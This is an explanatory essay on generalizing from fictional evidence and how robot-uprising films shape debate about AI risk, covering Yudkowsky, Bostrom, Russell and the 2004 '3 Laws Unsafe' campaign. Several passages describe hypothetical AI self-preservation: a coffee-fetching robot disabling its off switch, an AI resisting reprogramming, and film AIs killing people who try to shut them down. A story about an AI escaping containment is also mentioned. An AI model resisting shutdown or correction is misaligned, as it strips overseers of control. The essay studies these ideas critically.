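# Generalizing from fictional evidence, and whether robot-uprising films trivialize AI risk

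## What the dispute is about

Generalization from fictional evidence is the practice of drawing conclusions about the real world from events that an author invented for a story. People who warn about advanced AI mostly encounter it when they describe their worry and the listener asks, "Like the Terminator?" Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, reported in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that some version of this was the first response more than half the time. His reply was "Well, no, not exactly." Fifteen years later, in *The case for Terminator analogies*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias imagined the same conversation for the newsletter Slow Boring, but had the AI researcher answer "Basically!"

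People disagree about what robot-uprising films have done to public thinking about AI. Some of those who expect catastrophe from AI think the films make the warning look silly, and newspapers add to this worry when they print a picture of the Terminator beside an article on the subject. Others think the films have already taught the public the main idea. Sceptics of the danger think the films created much of the fear.

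### The warning and the coffee robot

The warning about AI risk is that AI systems may become better than people at planning and at getting things done in the world. They may also pursue goals that people did not intend, and people may then be unable to correct or stop them.

In a 2016 article for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the Hollywood version of AI risk, in which machines turn evil of their own accord and lead armies of killer robots, "just silly". He worried instead that a machine could become extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the same worry in 1960, writing that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really desire.

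The usual explanation for why a machine would resist interruption is instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Russell's example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. His lecture slides set out its reasoning in three steps: it must fetch the coffee, it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and so it must disable its off switch. This reasoning doesn't depend on a fear of death, and the second step would still hold if the task were counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi.

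The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the general thesis more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with the final one. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. An agent with no built-in concern for its own survival would usually still have a reason to survive if its goal lay some way in the future. But software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular computer, and Bostrom thought that keeping its goals unchanged would matter more to such an agent than keeping its body. Russell also proposed a way to avoid this problem. A robot that wants to give people what they value, but is unsure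 what that is, gains from letting them switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something they did not want.

Not everyone accepts that machines would behave this way. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* names economic disruption, failures in life-critical systems and weapons in the hands of bad actors as real risks of AI. It questions the fear of power-hungry robots on the grounds that it is unclear why an AI would want to take over the world. On Bostrom's account, an AI could want to do so as a means to some other goal. The disagreement is therefore about whether the AI systems people actually build will have firm enough goals and enough foresight for the coffee robot's reasoning to apply to them.

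By September 2026 this had become general news. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported for Scripps News that people in the AI industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, said such fears had surged over the previous week. News outlets also covered films about AI. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) discussed the long history of killer AI in cinema for NPR in *Cineplexity*, with a description saying that these works now "feel more real than ever". ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) had suggested films and television shows about AI taking over the world in July, joking that so far AI was doing so only metaphorically.

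### The films

Four stories come up again and again, and the details matter because people on each side appeal to them.

*The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) share a backstory that happens almost entirely off screen. Skynet is a military AI that the United States trusts to run its defences. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. The second film adds that Skynet learns at great speed and becomes self-aware, and that its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Most of the screen time goes to the killer androids that Skynet sends back in time. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays one of them in the first film and its reprogrammed double in the second.

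In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that does not seem to exist, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, unaware that it can read their lips. HAL kills one of them and the hibernating crew, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important to risk. The survivor gets back into the ship and shuts HAL down module by module.

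*The Matrix* (1999) is set long after humanity lost a war against intelligent machines. The machines grow people in pods, harvest energy from their bodies and keep their minds in a simulation of ordinary life. A small band of free humans is still fighting.

*I, Robot* (2004) takes its title and premise from Isaac Asimov, who began writing about robots partly to protest stories in which they threaten their makers. His stories gave every robot Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. In the film, a central computer named VIKI concludes that people will drive themselves extinct if left alone, interprets the Laws as requiring it to prevent this, and has its robots put American cities under curfew.

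The films' plots match the warning to different degrees. HAL and the Skynet of *Terminator 2* turn on people about to switch them off, which is roughly the coffee robot's position. VIKI follows an instruction to an end its makers never meant, so it comes closer to Russell's worry about purposes than Skynet does. The pods of *The Matrix* correspond to nothing in the argument. In all of the stories, the human characters can keep up the fight or win it, as an adventure film requires, but many who give the warning fear an AI so much more capable than people that there would be practically no fight.

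### Four claims that people run together

When someone objects to a Terminator comparison, the objection may be any of several different things. One is a claim about reasoning: films are no evidence about AI. A screenwriter needs a villain, and would need one whether advanced AI turned out to be harmless or lethal. Probability theory makes the point exact. On learning of some observation, a person should adjust the odds of a hypothesis like this:

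odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

Hollywood would have made a successful film about a murderous computer whether or not advanced AI would be dangerous, so the film's existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds that advanced AI would be dangerous. An author who knows the subject well may put a considered forecast into a story. That forecast deserves some weight, but its weight comes only from the author's knowledge and reasons.

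Rejecting a warning about AI because it sounds like a film also treats fiction as evidence, which people who use this objection against the films do not always notice. If *The Terminator* cannot support the warning, a resemblance to the film cannot count against it either.

The other three claims concern audiences. The trivialization charge is that robot-uprising films make real warnings about AI sound like entertainment, so people dismiss them. The journalist Kelsey Piper has made this charge, and she reacted very negatively when Yglesias put the Terminator analogy to her. The familiarity claim is that well-known films help audiences understand the warnings and take them seriously. Yglesias supports this claim by arguing that most people will never read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, while a great many have seen Schwarzenegger on screen.

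The exaggeration charge comes mostly from sceptics of AI risk, who say that films make people fear AI more than the facts warrant. In an earlier BBC article that Yglesias quotes, Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, dismissed the prospect of an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, saying "that's not going to happen". Daniel Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* starts from a ruder remark by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with concerns that somebody might be able to address, such as biased content, and people who "saw Terminator too many times".

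The claim that films are not evidence about AI risk can be true whatever effect they have on viewers. If *Terminator 2* had persuaded every viewer to take the risk seriously, the claim that familiar films help would be right, but the film would still be no evidence, because its events are invented. The odds that advanced AI is dangerous would also be the same if the film had made every viewer laugh at the subject or lie awake over it. A person can therefore consistently hold that the films prove nothing and that they are a good way to start a conversation. This means Yudkowsky and Yglesias disagree less than their opposite replies suggest, though they do disagree about whether a conversation that starts with a film can move beyond it.

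The claims about audiences conflict more directly. On the trivialization charge, films lower people's concern about AI, while on the exaggeration charge they raise it. Both could still be true of different people, since films might lower concern among officials who dread looking foolish and raise it among teenagers who do not. The familiarity claim and the exaggeration charge both imply that films raise concern, but they differ on whether the added concern is justified. No study of audiences can answer that, because it depends on how dangerous AI is.

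### Two mental shortcuts

The availability heuristic helps explain how a film that nobody believes might still change minds. It is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but a vivid story can supply an example of something that never happened. Yudkowsky wrote of such films, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." The BBC article offered *Jaws* as a comparison, saying it gave many people an opinion of sharks that did not match the science. A swimmer who has seen it can picture an attack at once, and that ease feels like a reason to expect one.

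People using the absurdity heuristic judge a claim improbable because it sounds silly, without examining the reasons for it. This too is usually right, and nobody could get through a day without it. It fails when there are good reasons for the claim that the person never considers. In 1913 the authorities prosecuted the radio pioneer Lee de Forest for fraud, citing as absurd and deliberately misleading his statements that the human voice could soon be sent across the Atlantic. Engineers did it two years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes the error as refusing to consider a claim any further, as when a man finds evolution too absurd to think about.

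The availability heuristic would help to explain the charge that robot-uprising films exaggerate AI risk, and the absurdity heuristic would help to explain the charge that they trivialize it. A single film might trigger both heuristics by making a machine uprising easy to picture and embarrassing to mention.

### What evidence would bear on each claim

No survey can show whether films are evidence about AI. A critic could challenge the claim that they aren't by showing that the ratio in the formula is far from 1, for instance with a record of science-fiction plots that forecast technology better than informed guesswork. An experiment could measure how often people make the mistake of treating films as evidence. If viewers give higher probabilities to the particular things a film showed after watching it, they are treating its plot as information.

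A survey experiment could test both the trivialization charge and the familiarity claim. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a warning about AI either on its own or with a mention or picture of *The Terminator*, then compare how serious they rated it. Lower ratings in the *Terminator* group would support the trivialization charge, and higher ratings would support the familiarity claim. The researchers would also need to ask what readers understood the argument to be, because the film reference might make the argument easier to follow but less respected, or make readers more worried about armed androids without helping them understand the warning.

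Anecdotes are weaker evidence here, because an official who dismisses a warning with a joke about Skynet might have dismissed it anyway.

Nearly everybody in both groups of such an experiment will already have heard of the Terminator, so it can measure the immediate effect of a reminder but is little help in estimating how four decades of films have affected the public as a whole. Comparing people who have seen many robot films with people who have seen few comes closer to measuring that long-term effect, but the two groups probably differed before they saw any of the films. Assigning people at random to watch a film deals with this problem, but it measures only the effect of one evening's viewing.

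Supporting the exaggeration charge requires both evidence that films frighten people and a standard for how much fear the facts warrant. People on the two sides of the argument about AI risk do not share such a standard, and any standard has to change as AI develops. The BBC article reassured readers partly by saying that the AI of the day could just about play board games and recognise faces. When Yglesias quoted it in 2022, AI systems were already drawing pictures to order.

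## Early warnings, and the 2004 campaign around the film I, Robot

Some of the earliest writing on AI catastrophe warns about films. Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a 2002 survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential, describes what he called good-story bias. He noted that much of what people hear about the future comes from entertainment. If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, then scenarios that make good stories will feel more familiar than they should, and people will overestimate how likely those scenarios are.

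Bostrom's example was sudden extinction. Hardly anyone has seen a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a story in which human heroes drive off monsters or robot warriors. But someone who has seen the second story many times and never the first may dismiss the first as too far-fetched, only because nobody films it. This is an example of the absurdity heuristic.

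Bostrom advised people who suspect this bias in themselves to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. He expected this correction to shift probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to turn into stories, and possibly to raise the total. His paper's list of dangers includes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the goals people mistakenly gave it. That scenario has no villain or long war, so a reader who took his advice might worry more about AI even while worrying less about robot armies.

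The advice is hard to apply because Bostrom didn't estimate the size of the bias. He called the psychology of risk perception a messy field, described the data on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous, and cited no experiment on films. Halving the odds someone gives to a robot war would be correct if films had doubled them, but would introduce a new error if films had had no effect. The correction should only undo the films' effect, because dullness doesn't make a scenario more likely.

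### Human motives in machines

A year earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had made a more specific complaint in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document he wrote for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small nonprofit that wanted to build AI that would benefit people. He argued that people instinctively guess what other minds will do, and that these instincts evolved when humans were the only intelligent minds around. The instincts work well on humans, but people also apply them to every other kind of mind.

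He asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A person would punch back without thinking. A young AI might only note that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. If it knew more about people, it might realize the punch was deliberate and ask the attacker to stop wanting to hit it. It would punch back only if it understood that people hit less often when they expect to be hit in return, and judged that this benefit outweighed the trouble that would follow. Humans evolved the reflex because it helped their ancestors, but a programmer would have to build it into an AI deliberately.

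Yudkowsky made the same argument about rebellion. Humans evolved to resent low status because rank in the tribe helped decide who got food and mates. An AI without that history might still do terrible things, but not out of resentment, and he guaranteed that it would not make a speech saying humanity's time was over.

He still warned that AI could be dangerous. In one of his examples, an AI whose only goal is to keep a city's traffic moving might start running over pedestrians to speed things up, simply because it doesn't recognize this as bad. The institute's short introduction to the subject, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), gives a similar example of an AI whose fixed, highest goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists reprogramming because it predicts that its altered self would paint fewer cars green. *What is Friendly AI?* proposed building AI that treats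 its goals as uncertain and open to correction by people, an idea close to Russell's later proposal for a robot that accepts being switched off. A later Singularity Institute paper also dismissed robot rebellion out of resentment as science fiction, and argued that the danger was competition for resources that people need to survive.

The argument about human motives is weaker for today's AI systems. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI's motives would come from its design, and he reasoned that a complex human trait was no more likely to appear by itself in source code than a pizza was to grow on a palm tree. He conceded that an AI would probably have read the internet and found thousands of hints that people punch back. Companies now train language models to imitate enormous quantities of human writing, including stories about robots, so a model could pick up patterns of resentment or revenge that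 no programmer intended.

Yudkowsky wrote that Hollywood had "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". People who picture the AI as a slave think about how to restrain it, and people who picture it as an ally think about whether it will betray them. Both groups keep adding safeguards against an AI that already wants to do harm, but he thought the important work was to build one that doesn't.

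*Creating Friendly AI* lists film clichés about AI, such as the good AI that turns evil and instantly acquires every negative human emotion. Even so, below the list Yudkowsky named two clichés that he considered fairly realistic, including a newborn AI that takes over the world's computer networks in five minutes. His reason was that humans are bad at network security, which readers can check without relying on films.

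In an appendix he reviewed particular films. He thought *The Matrix* was excellent but its AIs were unrealistic as minds. He thought the longer cut of *Terminator 2* explained its reprogrammed android better than the cinema version did. In the longer cut, the boy hero flips a switch on the android's chip that lets it learn, then instructs it to behave like a human, whereas in the cinema version it becomes more human just by spending time with people.

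Yudkowsky apparently coined the name of the fallacy two years later, in a 2003 talk. This comes from *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a community website where he has published much of his writing. The entry, last edited in 2021, covers the talk in one sentence and doesn't give its title, place or exact date. It is a reasonable source for when the phrase appeared, but it doesn't describe what Yudkowsky told the audience, so the 2001 document is much better evidence of his early thinking.

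### The 3 Laws Unsafe website

By 2004, the institute's best-known writer had attacked Hollywood's picture of AI at length. That May, the institute began asking for volunteers for a campaign tied to the film *I, Robot*. Its notice, copied in the blog post *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), described a website that would coincide with the film's release on July 16. Asimov's stories had often explored how the Three Laws of Robotics fail, and the institute wanted to continue that tradition and encourage technical thinking about whether the Laws could make an AI moral.

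The site launched the day before the film opened. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, called the film's release "a wonderful chance to engage more people" in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004). He promised articles, weekly poll questions, a blog about the film and the Laws, a newsletter, and a reading list that went beyond the film to subjects such as cognitive science and nanotechnology.

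It's less clear who wrote the articles, because the announcement mentions "several authors" without naming them. Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, was probably one of them. Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, quoted an essay Anissimov wrote against the Laws in 2004, but did not say where it had appeared.

Known coverage of the campaign is modest. The popular blog Boing Boing (2004) ran Emerson's announcement under his name on the day of the film's release, which publicized the site but didn't independently assess it. Five years later, in *Beyond Asimov*, the robotics researchers Murphy and Woods recalled the campaign as an attempt to counter what the public expected of robots after the film. They mentioned an event as well as a website, though Emerson had announced only the website. These accounts give no visitor numbers or poll results,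 so they don't show whether the campaign reached beyond people who already followed the subject.

### What was wrong with the Three Laws

The campaign had something to debunk only if people took the Laws seriously. Emerson said they often did, but gave no examples. Murphy and Woods give his claim some support, observing that the media frequently discussed robots in terms of the Laws and that the Laws had become the subject of events and even scientific publications. Anyone who regarded the Laws as a working safety method was generalizing purely from fictional evidence, since Asimov's robots obey them only because he wrote them that way.

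Some objections concerned the wording of the Laws. They are in English, and a machine would need definitions of "harm" and "human being" before it could obey them. Members of a futurist mailing list were arguing about this on the day the May notice circulated. One suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might decide it had become a god and was therefore no longer a robot to which the Laws applied. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, replied that programmers could prevent this by having each machine refer to itself as "this unit". But he left "harm" and "human being" undefined, and said that English changes too much for anyone to translate more than a snapshot of it into machine code.

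The Laws can conflict even when their terms are perfectly defined. In one Asimov story, a robot receives an order that takes it into danger. It repeatedly approaches to obey the order and retreats to protect itself, until a man triggers the First Law by risking his own life. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which forbids robots to harm humanity as a whole and overrides the other three. Tymes pointed out that an AI convinced of its own importance could then count its deactivation as a terrible harm to humanity and act first against anyone planning it. The AI would be reasoning as the coffee robot did, but its goal would be the good of humanity instead of coffee.

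Anissimov's essay went further and questioned whether rules of any kind would work. He argued that every set of rules has conflicts and grey areas, and that writing a statement is much easier than building a mind that believes it. A robot might misapply a law in a complicated situation if it did not understand why the law existed, and one able to reprogram itself might change the law in unexpected ways.

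Another complaint was that the Laws are "adversarial", a word from a text quoted in the blog post *Asimov Laws* (2004). As the institute had explained in *What is Friendly AI?* three years earlier, such laws assume a machine that wants to do something else and has to be held back. Writers like this arrangement because the story can begin when the restraint breaks, so good-story bias may help explain why it seems the natural way to control a robot. The institute wanted to build an AI that would not need restraining because it already wanted what was good for people.

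These objections are good reasons to reject the Laws as a guarantee of safety, but they are much weaker support for the institute's alternative. In the same announcement, Emerson advertised that alternative as advanced research towards a mind "humane in nature". Nobody had built such a mind, and "good for people" is at least as hard to define as "harm". Murphy and Woods proposed a more modest replacement, with three laws of their own. The first requires the people who deploy robots to meet high safety and ethical standards. The laws also allow a robot to protect itself only after it has handed over control of whatever it is doing.

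### Whether the campaign made the mistake it warned against

Critics of the Laws relied heavily on Asimov's plots as counterexamples, which resembles the habit Yudkowsky had complained about but is a different use of fiction. A single possible failure is enough to refute the claim that the Laws always keep people safe, and a reader can check that the failure follows from the wording of the Laws without trusting Asimov about robots. A story used this way is a thought experiment, and it can't show how often real machines would fail. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* makes both points, objecting that the Laws are a plot device and adding that Asimov's stories almost always show them going wrong.

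The campaign's use of the film passes a similar test. Anissimov's argument about rules and minds would be just as strong if *I, Robot* had never been made. The film affected only how many people might hear it. The institute also had a better reason than most to bring up a film, because it wanted to correct a belief that people had taken from fiction and could hardly do that without mentioning the fiction.

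Critics sometimes missed this distinction. In January 2008 the blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* named Anissimov and Yudkowsky among futurists who supposedly dismissed all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The description is odd, because Anissimov had promoted a campaign around a film and Yudkowsky had published a list of recommended novels. A LessWrong commenter on *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?* asked the more useful question of whether a writer may cite an AI from a novel as an illustration. By the reasoning above, a writer may, provided that the claim about real AI has independent support.

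Still, the campaign risked persuading people for the wrong reason. Someone who left the cinema and found a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" might have agreed with it at once because they had just watched the Laws go wrong. That visitor would have reached the institute's conclusion by generalizing from fictional evidence, the mistake the institute warned against. The timing of the campaign made this more likely, whatever the articles said.

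Because of the film, visitors also arrived thinking about which rules robots should obey, but the institute believed that rules were the wrong place to start. In a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky objects to films as starting points for much the same reason. Yglesias suggested in 2022 that a hit film could lead people to articles on alignment, which is roughly what the institute had tried. The weekly polls could have helped show which view fit this audience by asking visitors whether they had distrusted the Laws before they saw the film and what reason they would give now.

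## Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on fictional evidence

In a 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky turned his complaints about particular films into a general argument that people can go wrong without believing anything false. He was answering a reasonable defence of using a film to start a conversation about AI. People who do this don't claim the film is true, and science fiction writers have already put some thought into the future, so starting from nothing seems wasteful. Yudkowsky described several ways a film can still mislead people who don't believe it.

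### Stories have no probabilities

The good-story bias Bostrom described explains why some futures never appear in films. Yudkowsky thought correcting for this bias would not be enough, because the problem lies in the form of stories as well as in audiences' tastes. A forecaster who doesn't know something can spread probability over several answers, but a storyteller has to choose one.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody of a novel that gives probabilities instead of definite details. Bob Merkelthud creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying the only weapon that works on Space Monsters, which is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. There is also a significant chance that Susan Wifflefoofer is there instead. Nobody would read a novel like this, so authors settle every detail, even the colour of a character's earrings,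 including details they know nothing about.

A short title then makes all of these choices seem like one idea. *The Matrix* stands for separate claims about whether machines will fight a war against people, who will win, what the winners will want from the losers, and how they will keep the losers quiet. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is asking about all of these at once, usually without noticing.

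### The hundred-bit question

Yudkowsky put a rough number on the problem. He called the idea that AIs will put people into capsules a 100-bit proposition. A bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis, and a 100-bit proposition is so specific that it needs 100 doublings just to reach even odds. It therefore starts at odds of 1 to 2^100, and the odds improve like this:

| Bits of evidence | Odds in favour | Probability |
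|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^100 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| 50 | 1 to 2^50 | about 1 in 10^15 |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

After 98 bits of evidence, the idea is still more likely false than true, but it is one of a few possibilities worth discussing. Seven more bits make it nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to single out the possibility, and people who open with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" have skipped that step. Similarly, one call is enough to check whether a phone number belongs to a particular stranger, but someone first has to find out which of ten billion numbers to call.

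Yudkowsky didn't derive the figure of 100 bits, and nobody could say exactly how many bits a film's plot contains. The figure also applies to the plot, not to the warning about AI. The claim that a capable AI might resist being switched off leaves open whether there are capsules, a war or any robots at all. It therefore covers a huge number of possibilities that the plot excludes, and needs far less evidence. Sceptics and believers disagree in large part about how much less.

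### Us against them

Beginning with a film also determines what people discuss. *The Matrix* makes them think of robot armies that beat humanity after a long struggle, so they ask who would win, who ought to win and whether AIs will really be like that. They are less likely to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people build the first AIs. Yudkowsky also thought that films made the discussion feel like entertainment, in which his role was to offer an amazing vision of the future.

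Yudkowsky compared this to a debate on gun control in which the host introduces one guest as a "shooting freak". Journalists would ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot boy. He thought this was like asking whether a government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, because both questions exclude every other option.

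Yudkowsky's evidence for this was his own experience of such conversations. It shows that people ask these questions, but not that they would have asked better ones if nobody had mentioned a film. Someone who has never thought about AI may have no better starting point than a film.

### Treating a film as history

The fallacy gets its name from people's habit of reasoning as though a fictional event had happened somewhere, even when they know it didn't happen here. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet starts its nuclear war on August 29, 1997. Viewers didn't hide in fallout shelters that day, so they didn't take the film for a prophecy. Yet when Yudkowsky said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people asked him whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He thought they used the same tone as if they were asking whether it hadn't led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri.

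He found the same pattern in talk about connecting brains to computers. The Borg, in *Star Trek*, are cold, heavy-footed people with machine parts and a shared mind. After seeing three Borg, a viewer forms a category, as they would after seeing three zebras, and then expects a real person with a brain implant to belong to it. Journalists who did this wondered whether the future would contain Borg. Yudkowsky wanted them to ask how anyone knew that computer-assisted telepathy would make people less nice.

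Yudkowsky himself made the mistake of calling *The Matrix* an example while drafting the essay. He wrote early on that some people "defend their use of the example", and he left the sentence in so that he could correct it later. The film is not an example of what AI does, because its events never happened.

Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of fictional evidence was that other people's imaginations replace one's own. Remembering a scene is quick and feels like thinking, so people think no further. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a growing number of AI researchers who share this worry but want new fiction to help people picture futures in which algorithms don't destroy the planet. The two positions are compatible because writing a new story requires using one's own imagination, though the story still wouldn't show how probable its future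 is.

### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky (2008) also made the argument for academic readers, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, as part of a survey of experiments on human error. He wrote the chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and had a draft by August 2006, before the 2007 essay. He complained that media stories cited the Terminator films "as if they were documentaries", and defined the fallacy as a mixture of the availability heuristic and anchoring.

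Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever number or idea is at hand and adjust too little. In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 15 and 45% among those who had seen 65, although they all believed the wheel was random. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. In another experiment, people guessed when Einstein first visited the United States, and the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 shifted their answers about as much as plausible ones did.

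Yudkowsky asked how much more a whole film could influence people if a number on a wheel can shift their estimates. This is a guess by analogy. The experiments measured people's estimates of a quantity moments after they saw a number, whereas a film supplies characters and events, and people may discuss AI years after watching it. The experiments make it plausible that a film could influence someone who knows it is fiction, but they don't show that films have done so or by how much.

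The chapter's discussion of detail is more directly relevant. Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, because whenever the detailed version comes true, the plain version does too. Yet people often judge the detailed version more probable. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group, asked about the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, gave significantly higher probabilities. Business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while a separate group offered $7.44 for cover on the entire trip, including that flight.

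Filmmakers need hours of detail to make a story convincing, but in a forecast, Yudkowsky wrote, "every added detail is an extra burden".

### The plot and the danger behind it

A made-up example shows how heavy that burden is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will do people catastrophic harm in some way or other. A film then adds five details. The AI controls nuclear weapons, it turns on its makers without warning, it fires the missiles, it builds humanoid soldiers to hunt the survivors, and the survivors hold out for decades. To be generous, give each detail an even chance, assuming that the danger is real and the details before it came true. The probability of the whole plot is

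10% × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 10% ÷ 32 ≈ 0.3%

Someone who left the cinema giving this plot a 10% chance would be overestimating its probability by a factor of about 32. They couldn't justify the 10% by raising their estimate of the general danger, because given these details, that estimate would have to be 320%.

Now suppose that a sceptic proves that the plot is impossible. The remaining danger is everything in the original 10% except the plot, as a share of everything that can still happen:

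(10% − 0.3%) ÷ (100% − 0.3%) ≈ 9.7%

The sceptic has completely refuted the film's scenario, but this lowers the estimated risk by only about a third of a percentage point. Generalizing from fiction is therefore as much a mistake when it leads to dismissal as when it leads to alarm. A person who says that AI is safe because nobody will build humanoid soldiers has treated one detailed story as though it were the whole danger, just as a frightened viewer does.

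The exact result depends on the invented numbers. If the danger, should it occur, would almost certainly follow the plot, then the plot would account for most of the danger's probability, and refuting it would be good news. A critic of the warning can therefore make progress by arguing against a claim that most of the dangerous scenarios depend on, such as the claim that capable AIs will have stable goals, but not by arguing against a detail like the robots' red eyes.

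In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky pointed out that reassuring stories have the same weakness. His example was a promise that nobody needs to worry about war fought with molecular machines, because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, keep it from spreading and hold it back until there is a defence against every kind of attack. Each part may sound likely, but all of them have to hold. If seven safeguards each have an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is only 48%.

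He also cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had criticized the American government for guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism while taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Applied to AI, this would mean choosing precautions that help in many scenarios over a defence against the robot uprising familiar from films.

### When the author knows the subject

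One objection is that some novelists are experts. Yudkowsky encountered it in a conversation about Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who wrote science fiction. Someone argued that Vinge did not expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized he was defending a fictional character as if he were real.

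Yudkowsky conceded that Vinge's decision to write the character that way deserved some weight. Under Bayes' rule, the weight depends on how much more likely Vinge would have been to write a weak Tunç if he expected little from such interfaces than if he expected a lot. He had a strong reason to do so in both cases, because a character with godlike powers would have ruined the plot. If his real opinion made the choice 20% more likely, the novel would supply about a quarter of a bit of evidence about that opinion. It would be even weaker evidence about the interfaces, since Vinge could have been wrong.

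An interview or an essay by Vinge would have been a better source. In an essay, an author can say how confident he is and why, without having to keep the hero in danger.

### Stories as thought experiments

A story can show that something is conceivable without being evidence about what will happen. In his story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky invites the reader to think of an AI as a crowd of very clever people who think far faster than their captors and can reach them only through a narrow channel. A reader who was sure that an off switch and close observation would contain any AI may be less sure after reading it. The story describes a way an AI might escape, which counts against the claim that escape is impossible but does not show that an AI would escape.

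The reader still has to check whether the confident claim was wrong or the clever plan in the story depends on a hidden assumption that would fail in reality. People who enjoyed the story tend to forget the second possibility.

The coffee robot and Asimov's plots are thought experiments of this kind, because readers can check the reasoning without the story. Readers can also check Skynet's motive for fighting a shutdown this way, but not the time travel or the decades-long resistance. The resistance is there only because the story needs a hero.

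### Safety writers' own stories

People who warn about AI tell a lot of stories, and critics can reasonably ask whether they follow their own rule against generalizing from fictional evidence. In a recent dialogue by Yudkowsky, two alien robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about what they will find on a planet. Klurl suggests specific possibilities, which Trapaucius thinks are far too unlikely to worry about. The planet turns out to be present-day Earth, where Klurl's suggestions are true.

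One reader called this a misuse of fiction because the robots' discovery looks like a test of their arguments, but Yudkowsky knew the answer before he wrote Klurl's guesses. The reader compared it to a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery. Both happen in real life, but the story misleads people about how often a win follows a prayer.

A defender of the dialogue replied that Klurl repeatedly denies being able to predict exactly what they will find, so the coincidence isn't supposed to support the argument. The defender also suggested that a story is fair if its events match what usually happens. For example, a story about someone who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair, because classes usually do help. This test is sensible, but readers can apply it only if they already know what usually happens. Nobody knows that about a civilization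 building minds more capable than its own, so the complaint is right that the ending of such a story can't add anything to the arguments in it, even if those arguments are good.

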